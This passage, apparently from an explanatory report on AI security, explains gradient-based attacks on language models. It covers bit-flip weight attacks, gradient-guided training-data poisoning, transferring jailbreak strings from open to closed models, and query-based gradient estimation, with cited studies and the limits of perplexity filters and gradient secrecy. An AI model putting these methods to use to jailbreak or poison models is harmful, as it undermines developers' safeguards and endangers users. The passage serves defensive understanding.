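Nonsense strings are fairly easy to detect because they are very improbable as ordinary text. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that developers commonly use perplexity filters to block such attacks. These filters take little compute and are worth having, but they can also flag computer code or an uncommon language, and they do nothing against a jailbreak written in fluent prose.

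Gradients with respect to the weights show which weights matter most for a given behaviour. *PRISONBREAK* used them to help choose which bits to flip. Here too, the gradient is only a guide. In the one-weight model with *w* = 2, input 3 and target 9, the gradient of −9 correctly predicts that raising *w* slightly will lower the loss, but raising *w* to 12 increases the loss from 4.5 to 364.5. Flipping a bit can change a weight by far more than that, so *PRISONBREAK* still had to test the candidate flips.

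Gradient information can also make poisoned data more effective. A training example changes a model only through the gradient it produces, so an attacker with a similar model can estimate which innocent-looking examples would push the weights in a chosen direction. Jonas Geiping and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers in 2020. It is harder with a large language model, because the attacker has to predict the gradients of a model that doesn't exist yet and will change throughout training. Souly's and Hu's teams successfully attacked pretraining data without using gradient information.

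### Transfer from open models to closed ones

Companies that keep their weights secret also keep outsiders from computing gradients. An attacker can instead use an open model's gradients to search for attacks, then try them on the closed model. This sometimes works, because models learn from similar text and can develop similar weaknesses.

Zou's team found in 2023 that attack strings built using open models often worked on GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. They suggested that the strings worked on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If that is right, distillation may give attackers a better stand-in for the original model, as well as a cheaper product for competitors.

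Later evidence makes transfer look less dependable. In 2024, Nicholas Meade and colleagues tested such strings on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Purpura and colleagues write that only a few gradient-based methods have shown promise against closed models.

The test results from late 2026 don't give a separate success rate for strings found with an open model's gradients, so they don't show how much an open model helps in attacking today's best closed models. The closest evidence is that some old prompt injections still worked when OpenAI replayed them against GPT-6 Astra, but those injections came from competitions rather than a gradient search.

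### Why secret gradients are only a partial defence

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can estimate it by making small changes and measuring their effect. In the one-weight model, this takes only two queries and knowledge of the target. The loss is 4.5 at input 3 and about 4.4402 at input 3.01. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives −5.98, close to the true gradient of −6 with respect to the input.

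For a language model, the same approach takes a huge number of queries, and it is much less effective if the service returns only text. Each query costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Secrecy therefore helps by making the search slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

Hiding gradients doesn't change how a model responds to a harmful prompt once someone finds one. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner illustrated this in 2018 with nine published defences for image classifiers. Seven worked largely by making gradients useless to an attacker, and the researchers got round six of those completely and the other one partly.

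Attackers can also find jailbreaks without gradients, by writing them by hand or by having a language model write and revise them automatically. The developer of a closed model has one advantage, because it can run a gradient search on its own model and train against whatever it finds. Publishing the weights lets everyone else run the same search.
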